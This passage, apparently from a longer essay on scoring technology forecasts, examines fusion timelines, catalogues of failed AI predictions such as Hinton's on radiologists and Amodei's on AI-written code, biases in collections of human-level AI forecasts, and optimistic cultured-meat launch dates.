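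Laser fusion also kept its funding, largely because it is useful for weapons research. In 1975 officials forecast break-even during the 1978 fiscal year. The National Ignition Facility in California achieved it in 2022. The forecast ratio is therefore about 16, although the very short forecast inflates the figure, as with Papert's summer plan. The facility was also late. According to Fumento (2017), in *State of the Union*, its managers planned to open it in 2003 for $1 billion and to reach ignition, a self-sustaining reaction, in 2010, but it cost at least $4 billion.

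Robert Hirsch, who began the 1976 planning, no longer believes in the tokamak, the machine at its centre. Fumento quotes his 2015 judgement that tokamak power "will almost certainly be a commercial failure", though Hirsch thought its lessons might help other designs. Dean, by contrast, thought that a tokamak proposed in 1990 would probably have achieved ignition by 2004 if the government had built it. Neither man can prove his case, because the programme never received full funding. On this defence, the 1976 plan therefore counts as neither a failure nor a success. The defence doesn't apply to Bhabha, who made his forecast without asking for a budget.

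### What 45 publications expected

A 2023 review covered more than the famous cases. The reviewers searched three academic databases for phrases such as "years away", followed up references, and found 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 with predictions of when fusion would arrive. They separated predictions of the first supply of power to a grid from predictions of the first commercial plant, used the midpoint of any range, and fitted lines and curves to the results.

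On their fitted curve, the average wait for the first power was 19.3 years in 1993, 28.3 in 2003, 27.8 in 2013 and 17.8 in 2023. They concluded that the joke is, technically, wrong. Converting the waits into dates gives a more mixed result:

| Year of forecast | Expected wait for first power | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 years | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 years | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 years | 2041 |
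| 2023 | 17.8 years | 2041 |

If a project is on schedule, the predicted wait falls by one year every year. The predicted wait for fusion power fell at exactly this rate from 2013 to 2023. Over the whole period, however, the straight-line fit shows it falling by only about 0.43 years a year, so the expected date slipped by more than half a year annually. This progress was much slower than forecasters expected, but the wait would not have fallen at all if fusion were always thirty years away.

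The sample has its own selection problems. It contains nothing from before 1985, so it misses Bhabha, Rose, Post and the 1976 plan. People who write about fusion also tend to work on it. The search phrases favour articles that discuss how many years away fusion is, and the reviewers counted a quoted estimate as the writer's own view, even when it came from an earlier work, so some of the data may simply repeat the joke. The reviewers acknowledged that their search was not systematic. A curve drawn through 45 statements about two different milestones also can't locate a turning point very precisely.

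### Current targets

Public projects mostly aim for the late 2030s or after. The British government plans to finish STEP, a plant that would generate electricity, by 2040. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, is an experiment and will not supply a grid. It was originally due to start in 2020 and reach full fusion in 2023. By 2017 its managers had changed these dates to 2025 and 2035. It missed the 2025 date, and a 2024 schedule puts full fusion in 2039.

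Companies are more optimistic. In a 2022 industry survey, three in four expected fusion to generate power in the 2030s. Their cumulative funding also rose from around $1 billion in 2020 to roughly $7 billion in 2024, according to a chart reproduced by Paz-Soldan. He describes the field as working on a "decadal timescale", but says this is not a promise of fusion in exactly ten years and depends on sustained investment. This forecast will be harder to score than the 1976 one, which specified the funding needed in each year.

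### A minimum forecast ratio

Because no fusion plant has supplied electricity to a grid, every forecast of fusion electricity is still censored. The minimum ratios below are calculated through the end of 2026. The forecast in the last row comes from a government advisory panel that assumed the budget would almost double by 1996.

| Forecast | Predicted date | Condition | Minimum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
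| Bhabha, 1955 | 1975 | None reported | 3.6 |
| Rose, 1968 | 1993 to 2003 | None reported | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| Post, 1971 | 1990 | Partly met | 2.9, if scored |
| ERDA's path III, 1976 | 1998 | Not met | 2.3, if scored |
| Advisory panel, 1990 | 2025 | Not met | 1.0, if scored |

These minimums rise every year. If the first plant starts up in 2040, Bhabha's ratio will be about 4.3 and Rose's between 2.1 and 2.9. If nobody ever builds one, the ratios have no upper limit. Averaging today's figures as if they were final therefore gives a correction factor that is too low. Statisticians have separate methods for events that have not happened yet.

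The five rows are also all forecasts of the same event. If fusion turns out to be unusually hard, all five forecasters were wrong for the same reason, and we would learn little from 50 more fusion forecasts about how well scientists predict progress on other problems.

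## Catalogues of wrong AI forecasts

People who doubt AI forecasts can consult whole catalogues of failures, several of them compiled in 2026, while those who doubt fusion forecasts usually rely on one joke. An early model for these catalogues is Navasky's *The Experts Speak* (1984), which he edited with Christopher Cerf. It printed the false story about the Patent Office. Nader told readers in *Navasky's Satire* that Navasky had started an "Institute of Expertology" and asked the public to send in examples of failed expertise for the book. One of Navasky's samples was an astronomer royal's remark that space travel was "utter bilge".

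That appeal was only for experts' errors, so readers had no reason to send in predictions that had proved right. The publisher, Penguin Random House, advertises a couple of thousand errors in the revised edition. The appeal also attracted quotations that people know only from hearing them repeated. Powell's description of *The Experts Speak* includes the answers to a short quiz, and one answer is "Bill Gates, Microsoft, 1981", almost certainly for the remark about 640K of memory that Gates denies making. Nobody would expect a random sample from Navasky, who had edited a satirical magazine, but his successors make more serious claims for their lists.

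### How forecasts get into the catalogues

The Boys Who Cried AI catalogue, in full *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), holds 37 records dating from 1958 to 2026. The Living Library, in a piece of the same title, credits it to Patrick Grady, who describes its purpose as "neither ridicule nor vindication". In the Archive's *Methodology & scope*, Grady sets four conditions for including a forecast. The forecaster must have had an identifiable role in AI, the forecast must name a year or short window, and the quotation must have a primary or "widely-cited secondary source". Finally, the forecast must either have passed its date and been wrong or retracted, or still be open and prominent.

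The last condition excludes every forecast that has already come true. An open forecast could still come true, but the Archive has only two statuses, "Closed (falsified)" and "Open", so Grady would then have to delete the entry or add a third status. Every closed entry is therefore a failed forecast, regardless of how often AI researchers have been right.

The date condition also excludes many mistaken sceptics. Grady collects forecasts that something will arrive by a certain time. Someone who predicts that machines will need centuries has not named a short window, so the prediction would not qualify even if the machines arrived next year.

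The remark that Life attributed to Minsky in 1970 meets the condition about sources, and the Archive prints it without mentioning his denial. As with the remark credited to Stewart, wide citation is poor evidence that the speaker said it. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), a list of 29 failures, also includes Minsky but notes that he disputed the quotation. It also notes that Alan Turing's forecast depended on computer memory and that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had given a most likely date rather than a promise.

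Grady has also had to choose deadlines for forecasters who gave only a range or a vague date. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person under a second, "either now or in the near future". The Archive sets his deadline at 2021, which is not in the quoted sentence. In 2001 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed that a self-improving AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, and the Archive lists him under 2010. At the end of 2026, his forecast ratio is at least 2.8 if we use 2010 and at least 1.3 if we use 2020. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg described better-than-human perception as a goal for the next five to ten years, and Grady used the later date.

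AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) includes successful forecasts as well as failed ones. Despite its title, it listed only 11 forecasts on 4 September 2026. Five were settled, with one hit and four misses. The hit was that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and OpenAI head Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

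By its own account, the Ledger logs the "loudest" predictions. This rule probably lowers the score, because Tetlock found that the media favour less accurate experts. Five forecasts are also too few to support a percentage. Even in a random sample, one hit in five would be compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 1% to 72% (95% confidence interval). The Ledger rates three of the open forecasts as on track. If all three come true before any other forecast fails, the score will rise from 20% to 50%.

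Some compilers admit that they select for failures. In *Eighty-two named predictions*, Cuth (2026) gathered technology forecasts made since 1940 and warned that he had collected those "that came due unfulfilled", because successes "don't make a compelling archive". He also warned that some quotations are paraphrases, that most entries still lack a link to a primary source, and that about a fifth required a judgement about what counted as success. Yet he concluded that smart people "consistently underestimate" how long hard technologies take, and that everyone in the industry does it. He would need the missing successes to show that, and without them readers cannot work out how much to discount the pattern.

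The State of AI Report, an annual review, grades every forecast it has made since 2018. Of the 59 graded so far, it counts 53% as hits, or 66% with partial credit. This rate can't be fairly compared with the Ledger's 20%, because the report grades its own forecasts and chooses its own questions, one of which was whether Nvidia would complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm. But the report published its forecasts before the outcomes were known, so the list includes successes as well as failures.

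### Geoffrey Hinton on radiologists

The Archive and the Ledger both include a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. At a 2016 conference in Toronto, he said people should "stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are doctors who interpret scans and X-rays. He said it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, because it could get a lot more experience. He added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

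The New Republic prints that last sentence. The reason about experience comes from a slightly paraphrased version in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, an online discussion. Hinton also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls "extraordinary confidence" and no objection from the two other AI researchers on stage.

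Retellers have treated the ten-year clause in several ways:

- **Leaving it out.** Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, a New York Times article, gave only the five years. So does the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions' *Geoffrey Hinton* entry, which lists the predicted arrival as 2021.
- **Cutting it from the middle.** The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* has an ellipsis where the ten years should be. *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper about breast imaging, joins the two halves with no ellipsis and changes "completely obvious" to "self-evident".
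- **Making it firmer.** Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, wrote "five years (or 10 at most)", which turns a concession into an upper limit.
- **Dropping both dates.** Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, wrote that algorithms would "soon" read images better than doctors.

Researchers have acted on the short version of the forecast. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* treated the five-year deadline as having passed and tested an AI on part of the British qualifying exam, in which candidates must report at least 27 of 30 X-rays correctly in 35 minutes.

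The missing clause moves the last date Hinton mentioned from 2021 to 2026 and contains part of his argument for his advice to stop training radiologists. Training takes five or six years, so if AI needed ten, students who started in 2016 would have several years of useful work after qualifying. Hinton's answer was that existing radiologists could cover the gap. He was wrong, but readers of the short version don't learn that he had considered the question. His forecast isn't cautious even with the clause, since he still called the five-year date obvious.

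The catalogues also judge Hinton's forecast by the demand for radiologists or the number of them, but the event he put a date on was AI doing better than radiologists. He invited the other reading by telling people to stop training radiologists. Gans separates that advice from Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images. Grady counts the forecast as wrong because the number of American radiologists has grown. AI Forecast Ledger would have counted it as right only if demand or headcount had fallen by about 2021. The main figure in its Hinton entry is a projected 25.7% rise in the supply of American radiologists between 2023 and 2055, which is itself a forecast. The entry also cites an actual count, which rose from 30,723 to 36,024.

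By that test, the best evidence in his favour came out in September 2026. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 reported in *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) that researchers at Alibaba and a Zhejiang University hospital had published a model in Science that looks for 146 conditions in 18 abdominal organs. They compared its readings of 300 patients' CT scans with those of 26 radiologists. On average the model beat 23 of them, and three senior radiologists did slightly better. In the abstract of *RADAR*, the developers wrote that such a system can match human experts. The model is a large advance on most earlier radiology models, which looked for a single finding in one type of image. But it covers only the abdomen, and radiologists at work can also draw on a patient's history and laboratory results.

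Hinton's forecast ratio for abdominal CT is about 2 using the five-year date and about 1 using the ten-year date. His forecast for radiology as a whole is still censored, meaning the predicted outcome has not yet been observed.

Contrary to the forecast, the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers were advertising 7,469 posts in May 2026. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, went from about 260 radiologists in 2016 to over 400 while bringing more than 250 AI models into the department, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. Adoption has been slower elsewhere. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) puts the share of American radiologists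 who routinely used AI in 2025 at around 30%. Government insurance also requires a licensed doctor to do the final reading of any scan it pays for.

Hinton has since revised the forecast. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he told The New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. Two months later, in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said he had expected AI to interpret most medical images in about five years, "with radiologists just checking up on them". He thought he had been wrong "by about a factor of three", partly because doctors were more conservative than he had realised. His estimate gives a forecast ratio of 3 for an event that hasn't happened yet. When the interviewer calculated that this meant 2031, Hinton replied that he would be foolish to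 say exactly three after getting it so wrong once.

Like Simon's excuse about chess, the restriction to images came after the forecast had failed. The restriction is more believable than Simon's excuse, because people were excited about deep learning in 2016 because of its success with images. But reading most of the world's scans is a harder test than reading scans well, since hospitals also have to buy the software and trust it.

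By June 2026, Hinton considered his prediction about radiologists a bad one, for reasons that had little to do with AI. In the interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he said that cheaper readings had led doctors to order more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and only interpreted images. He remembered making the remark in "just a lecture at a hospital", but Gans heard it at a conference. Hinton may have said it in both places.

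### Dario Amodei on code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months. Fortune (2025) reported the first claim as "90% of all the code produced", and the Ledger marks it as missed.

That is correct for all code. In January 2026, four months after the later deadline, Fortune (2026) estimated that AI wrote about 20% to 40% of the code at most other businesses, but thought the forecast largely true of Anthropic itself. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, judged it probably false there too in any straightforward sense, and criticised Amodei for apparently calling it "absolutely true". Also that January, senior engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI said that AI wrote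 all of their own code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

Amodei's forecast, as reported, covered everybody's code, while the filing covers only Anthropic, which makes the tool and has more reason than most companies to use it. Even for Anthropic, the forecast was too early. September 2026 was 18 months after he made it, which is 3 times the wait he forecast if we use his six-month date and 6 times if we use his three-month date. Both ratios would be somewhat lower if the company passed 90% before September. For all code, the January figures give a ratio of at least about 1.7 against the six-month date.

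A reader who sees only "missed" learns none of this. According to Fortune, AI's share at other businesses had been close to zero three years earlier, and the forecast would also be marked "missed" if that share had stayed there. Nor does the reader learn that the forecast would have nearly succeeded, though only for Anthropic, if someone had corrected it in advance. Multiplying Amodei's six months by 3, the top of Todd's range for the leaders of AI companies, gives September 2026.

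The percentage depends on whether programmers count lines, contributions or hours saved, and a program can generate thousands of lines without saving anyone time. Redwood Research thought the share of merged lines was worth tracking because it is easier to measure than how much faster the work gets done.

### Accountability, and the record of a sceptic

The best reason to keep such lists is to hold forecasters accountable. Marcus argues that Musk's forecasts are often wrong, and always in the direction that helps his companies' share prices. He thinks technology reporters should therefore ask about Musk's motive as well as his record, as political reporters routinely do. Forecasts can also do damage. In 2020, graduates of American medical schools filled only 41% of the country's radiology training places, which The Pennsylvania Gazette attributes to students fearing the career was too risky.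 By 2024 the number choosing diagnostic radiology had nearly doubled.

Marcus's argument is strongest when it concerns one person. A complete list of Musk's dated forecasts would be good evidence about his next one, because the same man made them all under the same incentives. It would be much weaker evidence about the forecasts of an academic with no shares to sell. Grady and the Ledger also usefully include forecasts that are still open, since a forecaster then can't move the date without anyone noticing.

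The same method can be applied to sceptics. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Dan Luu checked the forecasts of Ed Zitron, the most widely cited AI sceptic he had come across. Luu, a programmer who once worked at Google, began by disclosing that he holds index funds and a few investments in start-ups, and that he once failed a phone interview at an AI laboratory. He had earlier checked the forecasts of well-known futurists, including optimists such as Ray Kurzweil, and found them generally wrong as well.

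Luu examined in detail a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology companies were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, and grew faster still in the first half of 2026. Google's parent company grew by 15% in 2025 and Microsoft by 17%. Zitron's evidence against Meta was a fall in Facebook's users, apparently taken from an outside firm's estimates, but Meta's own figures showed no sustained decline.

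Luu conceded that someone could say Meta is dying but hasn't died yet. Zitron gave no date for its death, so his remark has no forecast ratio, and Grady's rules would keep it out of the Archive even if it were about AI. Luu therefore also judged Zitron's reasoning, which he thought would seem implausible to anyone who knew how large companies work. He pointed out that a forecaster could have the same record of misses despite good reasons, or be right every time despite bad ones.

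Luu chose Zitron because so many people cite him, much as the Ledger collects the forecasts that drew the most attention. Luu's audit is a fair reason to doubt Zitron's next forecast, but it can't show how accurate sceptics in general have been.

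## Research collections built from public statements

Some researchers have tried to avoid relying on hand-picked failures by gathering all the public forecasts they could find on one question. One such collection covers human-level AI, and another covers cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells. The compilers included forecasts whether or not they had failed, so both collections are fairer than the catalogues of errors. But they still consist mostly of what people chose to say in public.

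### The human-level AI collection

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI research group then called the Singularity Institute, paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257 made since 1950, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong explains how he reduced each dated prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, or the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance. He had to decide case by case whether "within thirty years" was a range or an end date. He also included his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

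The 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* reported that predicted dates for AI were widely scattered, often 50 years apart. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, in 21 of the 62 forecasts labelled expert and 13 of the 33 others. Armstrong and Sotala also tested and rejected the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive around the end of their own lives, as only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

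Fifteen of the forecasts had already failed, and their waiting times looked much like the rest. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer forecasts might share the old errors. But a forecast of "20 years" made in 1960 and one made in 2010 name dates half a century apart, so the failure of the first doesn't make the second wrong. The similar waiting times are a reason to suspect that people chose them out of habit, but they can't show that the latest dates are too early.

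The paper's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts predict similar dates, was based on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date, and counted entries labelled "expert authority" as expert predictions. Exactly 62 entries had that label. An AI researcher who gave an argument or a model therefore counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others were in both groups, and Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. In a post with the same title, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and said that Grace could find the mistake because the data were public.

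AI Impacts, Grace's organisation for studying AI forecasts, sorted the forecasters into four groups. It separated people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), who aim directly at human-level machines, from other AI researchers. The medians below come from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Armstrong calculated the percentages, which Grace published with her correction.

| Group | Forecasts since 2000 | Median date of those | 10 to 25 years ahead (all forecasts) | More than 75 years ahead (all forecasts) |
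|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

Experts and outsiders therefore seem to differ, though six forecasts are too few to say much about a group. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse" but thought every group except the last favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

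AI Impacts also cut the collection from 95 entries to 65. It removed duplicates, repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, and entries that seemed to be about something other than general AI. It also removed several large surveys, each of which had carried the same weight as one person's forecast. The median predicted date, calculated by Armstrong's method, stayed at 2030.

All six forecasts from before 1980 in the cleaned data predicted a shorter wait than the collection's median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. These forecasts, which people retell most, were unusually optimistic even for published AI forecasts.

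### Why early dates are overrepresented

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why a collection like this would contain too many early dates. People tend to state opinions they think others don't share, so someone with an ordinary view of AI has little reason to write a book about it. This alone would favour very late dates as much as very early ones. But someone who expects human-level AI in ten years will also worry about it more than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers prefer the more alarming book.

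Collectors add their own bias when they ignore what AI Impacts calls reverse predictions, which say that AI will not arrive by a certain date. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that by 2029 no computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. The original collection recorded a forecast of 2029 for Kurzweil and nothing for Kapor, so a disagreement between two people appeared as one early forecast. AI Impacts corrected for this by also recording the latest year for which each person implied that AI was still unlikely, which is 2029 for Kapor.

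Another group of entries came from people who were apparently asked whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later, or never. The collection recorded everyone who chose the first answer as predicting AI in 70 years, a date that depended mainly on the question, and left out everyone else. This removed the pessimists, but it could also make optimists look cautious, because someone who expected AI in 20 years would have chosen the same answer.

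Even a careful collector will miss some predictions that a technology won't arrive by a given date, because nobody states them. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 will mention it. If we take the middle of each decade, the average date in the books is 2025, while the average date all ten writers expect is 2050.

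AI Impacts estimated the size of these biases by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people, who answer because someone asked them. About half of the seven surveys gave later dates than the public statements, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. The largest gap was 23 years, while one group of AGI researchers gave a date two years earlier than the matching statements. AI Impacts estimated, very roughly, that publication bias makes the median date in public statements too early by less than a decade.

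The true gap between the surveys and the public statements could be larger. The surveys usually asked for the year by which a person thought AI was more likely than not to exist, but someone who says in public that AI will exist by 2060 may expect it in 2030. The dates in the recorded statements are therefore later than some speakers really expected. One set of interviews also appears on both sides of the comparison, as a survey and as statements.

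The other main bias is that optimists are more likely to join the field, and the most optimistic of them may choose AGI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that AGI researchers' forecasts are about two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers, which are several decades earlier than everyone else's. Because these two groups of researchers make most of the forecasts, AI Impacts expects combined forecasts to be too early by "roughly decades". Surveys don't solve this problem, because about 80% of those AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers.

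AI Impacts treats these gaps as upper limits, since the people closest to the work may know more. It also compared the groups' forecasts with each other rather than with what happened, so the figures show that AGI researchers are more optimistic than other AI researchers, but not yet that they are too optimistic. If human-level AI arrives in 2033, for example, the AGI researchers' median will have been exactly right and the other AI researchers' median 18 years too late.

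### Where the forecasts came from

The 2012 paper describes Wang and Potter's search as systematic, but many of the forecasts they found came from sources close to them. Muehlhauser showed that about 70% of the 65 forecasts in the cleaned collection came from three groups. The earliest AI scientists made five of them, before 1971. Another 18 came from a close-knit set of futurists who got to know one another in the 1990s, largely on mailing lists. The third group, with 23 forecasts, was people the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

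Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created, and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky participated heavily in one of the mailing lists. Muehlhauser, who had helped to commission the collection, thought that searchers with friends in machine learning might have found a fairly different set of forecasts. While reading for other purposes, he came across several qualifying forecasts that the collection had missed.

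This affects how to interpret the apparent preference for dates about 20 years ahead. Forty-one of the 65 forecasts came from the futurists and Kruel's interviews. The futurists read and argued with one another for years, so their 18 forecasts are far from independent. Kruel's interviewees were more varied and included a leading mathematician and a historian, but they all answered much the same questions within two years. The collection is therefore useful evidence about a few communities but weak evidence about what scientists in general expected.

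### A reader's objection to famous cases

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five individual cases, including the Dartmouth proposal, Hubert Dreyfus's attack on early AI and Kurzweil's predictions. The abstract lists "the general overconfidence of experts" among the lessons.

A reader commenting under the preprint *[LINK] The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* objected to its choice of cases, arguing that it included Dreyfus because he had turned out to be partly right, and that overconfident predictions become famous because they are "more flashy". The reader added that if a group of experts had met in the 1960s and made very cautious claims, hardly anyone would remember them. Armstrong called this a "very valid point" but replied that overconfidence was almost universal, and that estimates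 free of selection bias, such as polls at conferences, seemed to show it as well.

Even if that is true, it doesn't show that experts promise results too soon. Overconfident people can be too sure of a late date as easily as an early one. David Levy was overconfident in the 1970s when he dismissed the idea of an electronic world chess champion as science fiction.

The polls also could not have shown that the dates were too early. Armstrong did not name any polls, but AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* lists three from conferences held before his reply. Their median dates for human-level AI were 2040, 2050 and 2056, which are all still in the future.

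The polls could have shown overconfidence before the outcome was known. Suppose one person is 90% sure that human-level AI will arrive before 2040, and another is 90% sure that it will arrive after 2060. At least one of them will be badly wrong. If most of the answers conflict like this, most respondents are too confident. This may be what Armstrong meant, since the 2012 paper also relied on how much forecasters disagreed. But we can't tell from the disagreement which side is wrong. The 1972 survey, by contrast, shows which way most people erred but not how sure they were.

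Conference polls are also subject to selection bias. The 2040 median came from people at a 2009 conference on AGI, the group that AI Impacts considers most likely to attract optimists. A poll includes attendees who rarely make public statements, but it misses people who thought the subject too unpromising to attend.

### Forecasts about cultured meat

Cultured meat is a better test because it has gone on sale. On 19 December 2020, a private members' club in Singapore served chicken nuggets that were about 70% cultured meat. Eat Just, the company that made them, sold them at a loss.

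Dullaghan (2021), in *Cultured Meat Predictions Were Overly Optimistic*, collected 273 public forecasts about cultured meat. Journalists at Mother Jones had already gathered 186 of them, mostly from companies and a few from researchers. Another 11 came from a charity evaluator, and Dullaghan found the other 76 while working on a different project. By September 2021, 84 had resolved, 9 correctly and 75 incorrectly.

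An update in January 2022 counted only forecasts of when cultured meat would be on the market. Of the 90 that had resolved by then, 10 were right and 80 were wrong. In September the figures had been 9 right and 56 wrong, so only one of the 25 forecasts that had come due since then was right. In all 80 errors, the forecaster expected more cultured meat to be on sale than there was.

Several of the nine successes Dullaghan listed in the first count are weak. Three said only that a product was "at least" some number of years away, so they came true because no product arrived sooner. Eat Just made a fourth in the week of the sale. A fifth, from 2014, expected a "commercially viable" product within seven years, but it is doubtful that a nugget sold at a loss qualifies. Bruce Friedrich of the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat, made a better prediction. In March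 2018 he said that cultured meat would be available at a high price within two to three years, and it took about two years and nine months.

The failed predictions vary just as much. The forum version of the post, *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, lists nine chosen at random, and the table shows the forecast ratios for five of them. The ratio for Aleph Farms, an Israeli company, uses the end of 2026 as its endpoint, and the others use the sale in Singapore.

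| Forecast | Time allowed | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Kosnik, June 2006: a processed meat product | 5 years, if well funded | 2.9 |
| Jason Matheny, August 2009: minced meat could be commercialised | 10 years | 1.1 |
| Eat Just, February 2018: its first cultured meat | To the end of 2018 | About 3 |
| Aleph Farms, December 2018: steak ready to sell | 2 years | At least 4 |
| Eat Just, February 2019: a chicken nugget in Asia | To the end of 2019 | About 2 |

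Matheny's ten-year forecast was off by only about 16 months, yet it counts as wrong just as Aleph Farms's does. A tally of right and wrong forecasts makes the record look worse than a list of ratios would, although the typical error was still large. A strict scorer might exclude Kosnik's forecast because it depended on funding and aggressive research.

Aleph Farms appears among both the successes and the failures. In one December 2018 report, the company said its product would not be on sale for at least two years, which was right. In another that month, it said the steak should be ready to sell within two years, which was wrong. The company won approval in Singapore in August 2026 and plans to reach restaurants there in 2027, according to *Aleph Farms to launch cultivated steak in Singapore after regulatory approval* (Chakraborty, 2026).

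The pandemic may explain some of the misses. A commenter on the forum estimated that half or more of the forecasts had deadlines in 2020 or later, when lockdowns closed laboratories and restaurants. The pandemic can't explain the misses with earlier deadlines, including both of Eat Just's in the table.

### Sandberg's objection

Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future of technology, suspected that the collection suffered from publication bias. He wrote that pessimists may ignore requests for a forecast because they think a technology is impossible or irrelevant, or may be reluctant to give a date because the timescale is so uncertain. The data fit this explanation. Once the nuggets were on sale, anyone who had said that cultured meat would take until 2030 could be proved wrong, but Dullaghan found no forecast that had failed by being too pessimistic.

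A study by the chemical engineer David Humbird shows how a detailed pessimistic forecast can go unheard. Open Philanthropy hired him to work out what cultured meat would cost at scale, and he spent more than two years on the 100-page report. He concluded that cultured meat would probably never compete with ordinary meat on price, and put the lowest production cost at about $17 a pound. According to The Counter's *Lab-grown meat is supposed to be inevitable* (2021), he quietly uploaded the report on 28 December 2020, just before the New Year holiday. A few months later the Good Food Institute published a study showing how the cost could fall to about $2.50 a pound within nine years, and promoted it to the press. A collection like Dullaghan's can take a date from the optimistic study but not from Humbird's, because he gave no year for cultured meat to become competitive.

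Sandberg's objection means that the 80 failures can't show what scientists in general expected. They are much better evidence about companies, which made most of the forecasts. These forecasts are partly advertising, since a company that tells investors its product is 15 years away will struggle to raise money. One commenter on the forum thought that firms might also need to sound optimistic to attract staff and press attention. For a reader who sees a new launch date in the news, the collection is still fairly direct evidence of how often such announcements come true, though Dullaghan warns that it is probably not representative.

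Selection also can't have excluded many correct predictions by companies. At the end of 2021 Eat Just was still the only company selling cultured meat, so every other company that had promised to launch a product by then was wrong, whether or not a journalist recorded the promise. The collection could still be missing companies that gave later dates or none. Few collections of forecasts allow this kind of check, and it makes the evidence against the companies' launch dates stronger than the sampling method alone would justify.

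Asking people directly brings in some of the missing pessimists, but it doesn't guarantee a better forecast. In 2022, Dullaghan's employer, Rethink Priorities, asked a small panel how much cultured meat the world would produce. Its *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050* reports the results and repeats Dullaghan's finding that companies had been systematically too optimistic. According to a summary in *Rethinking the future of cultured meat*, two outside evaluators thought the panel's forecasts were probably too low, partly because of an error in the units.

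Sandberg also thought that the forecasters had misjudged the speed of progress but perhaps not its outcome, which is still unknown. Mother Jones' *Culture Wars* (2025) reported that only a handful of high-end restaurants had served cultured meat, and some American states have banned it. Friedrich (2026), in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, argues that the science is sound and that the industry mainly lacks money and faster approvals. He cites a Dutch company, Mosa Meat, which says it has cut its costs by a factor of 100,000 since its first burger in 2013, to about €8 a pound by his calculation. Friedrich is an advocate, but he accepts that cultured meat does not yet match ordinary meat on price. Dullaghan's collection has 28 forecasts of when it will match ordinary meat on price. Three had failed by September 2021, and most of the others named a year between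 2024 and 2031.

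## Forecasts scored from complete lists and panels

Dullaghan's collection of cultured-meat forecasts depended on what companies chose to announce. Researchers can avoid part of that problem by scoring every entry in an old list of forecasts, or by putting the same questions to a panel and waiting for the outcomes. Either way, a forecast enters the sample before anyone knows whether it will fail. But the results still depend heavily on the choice of questions and on what counts as a correct answer.

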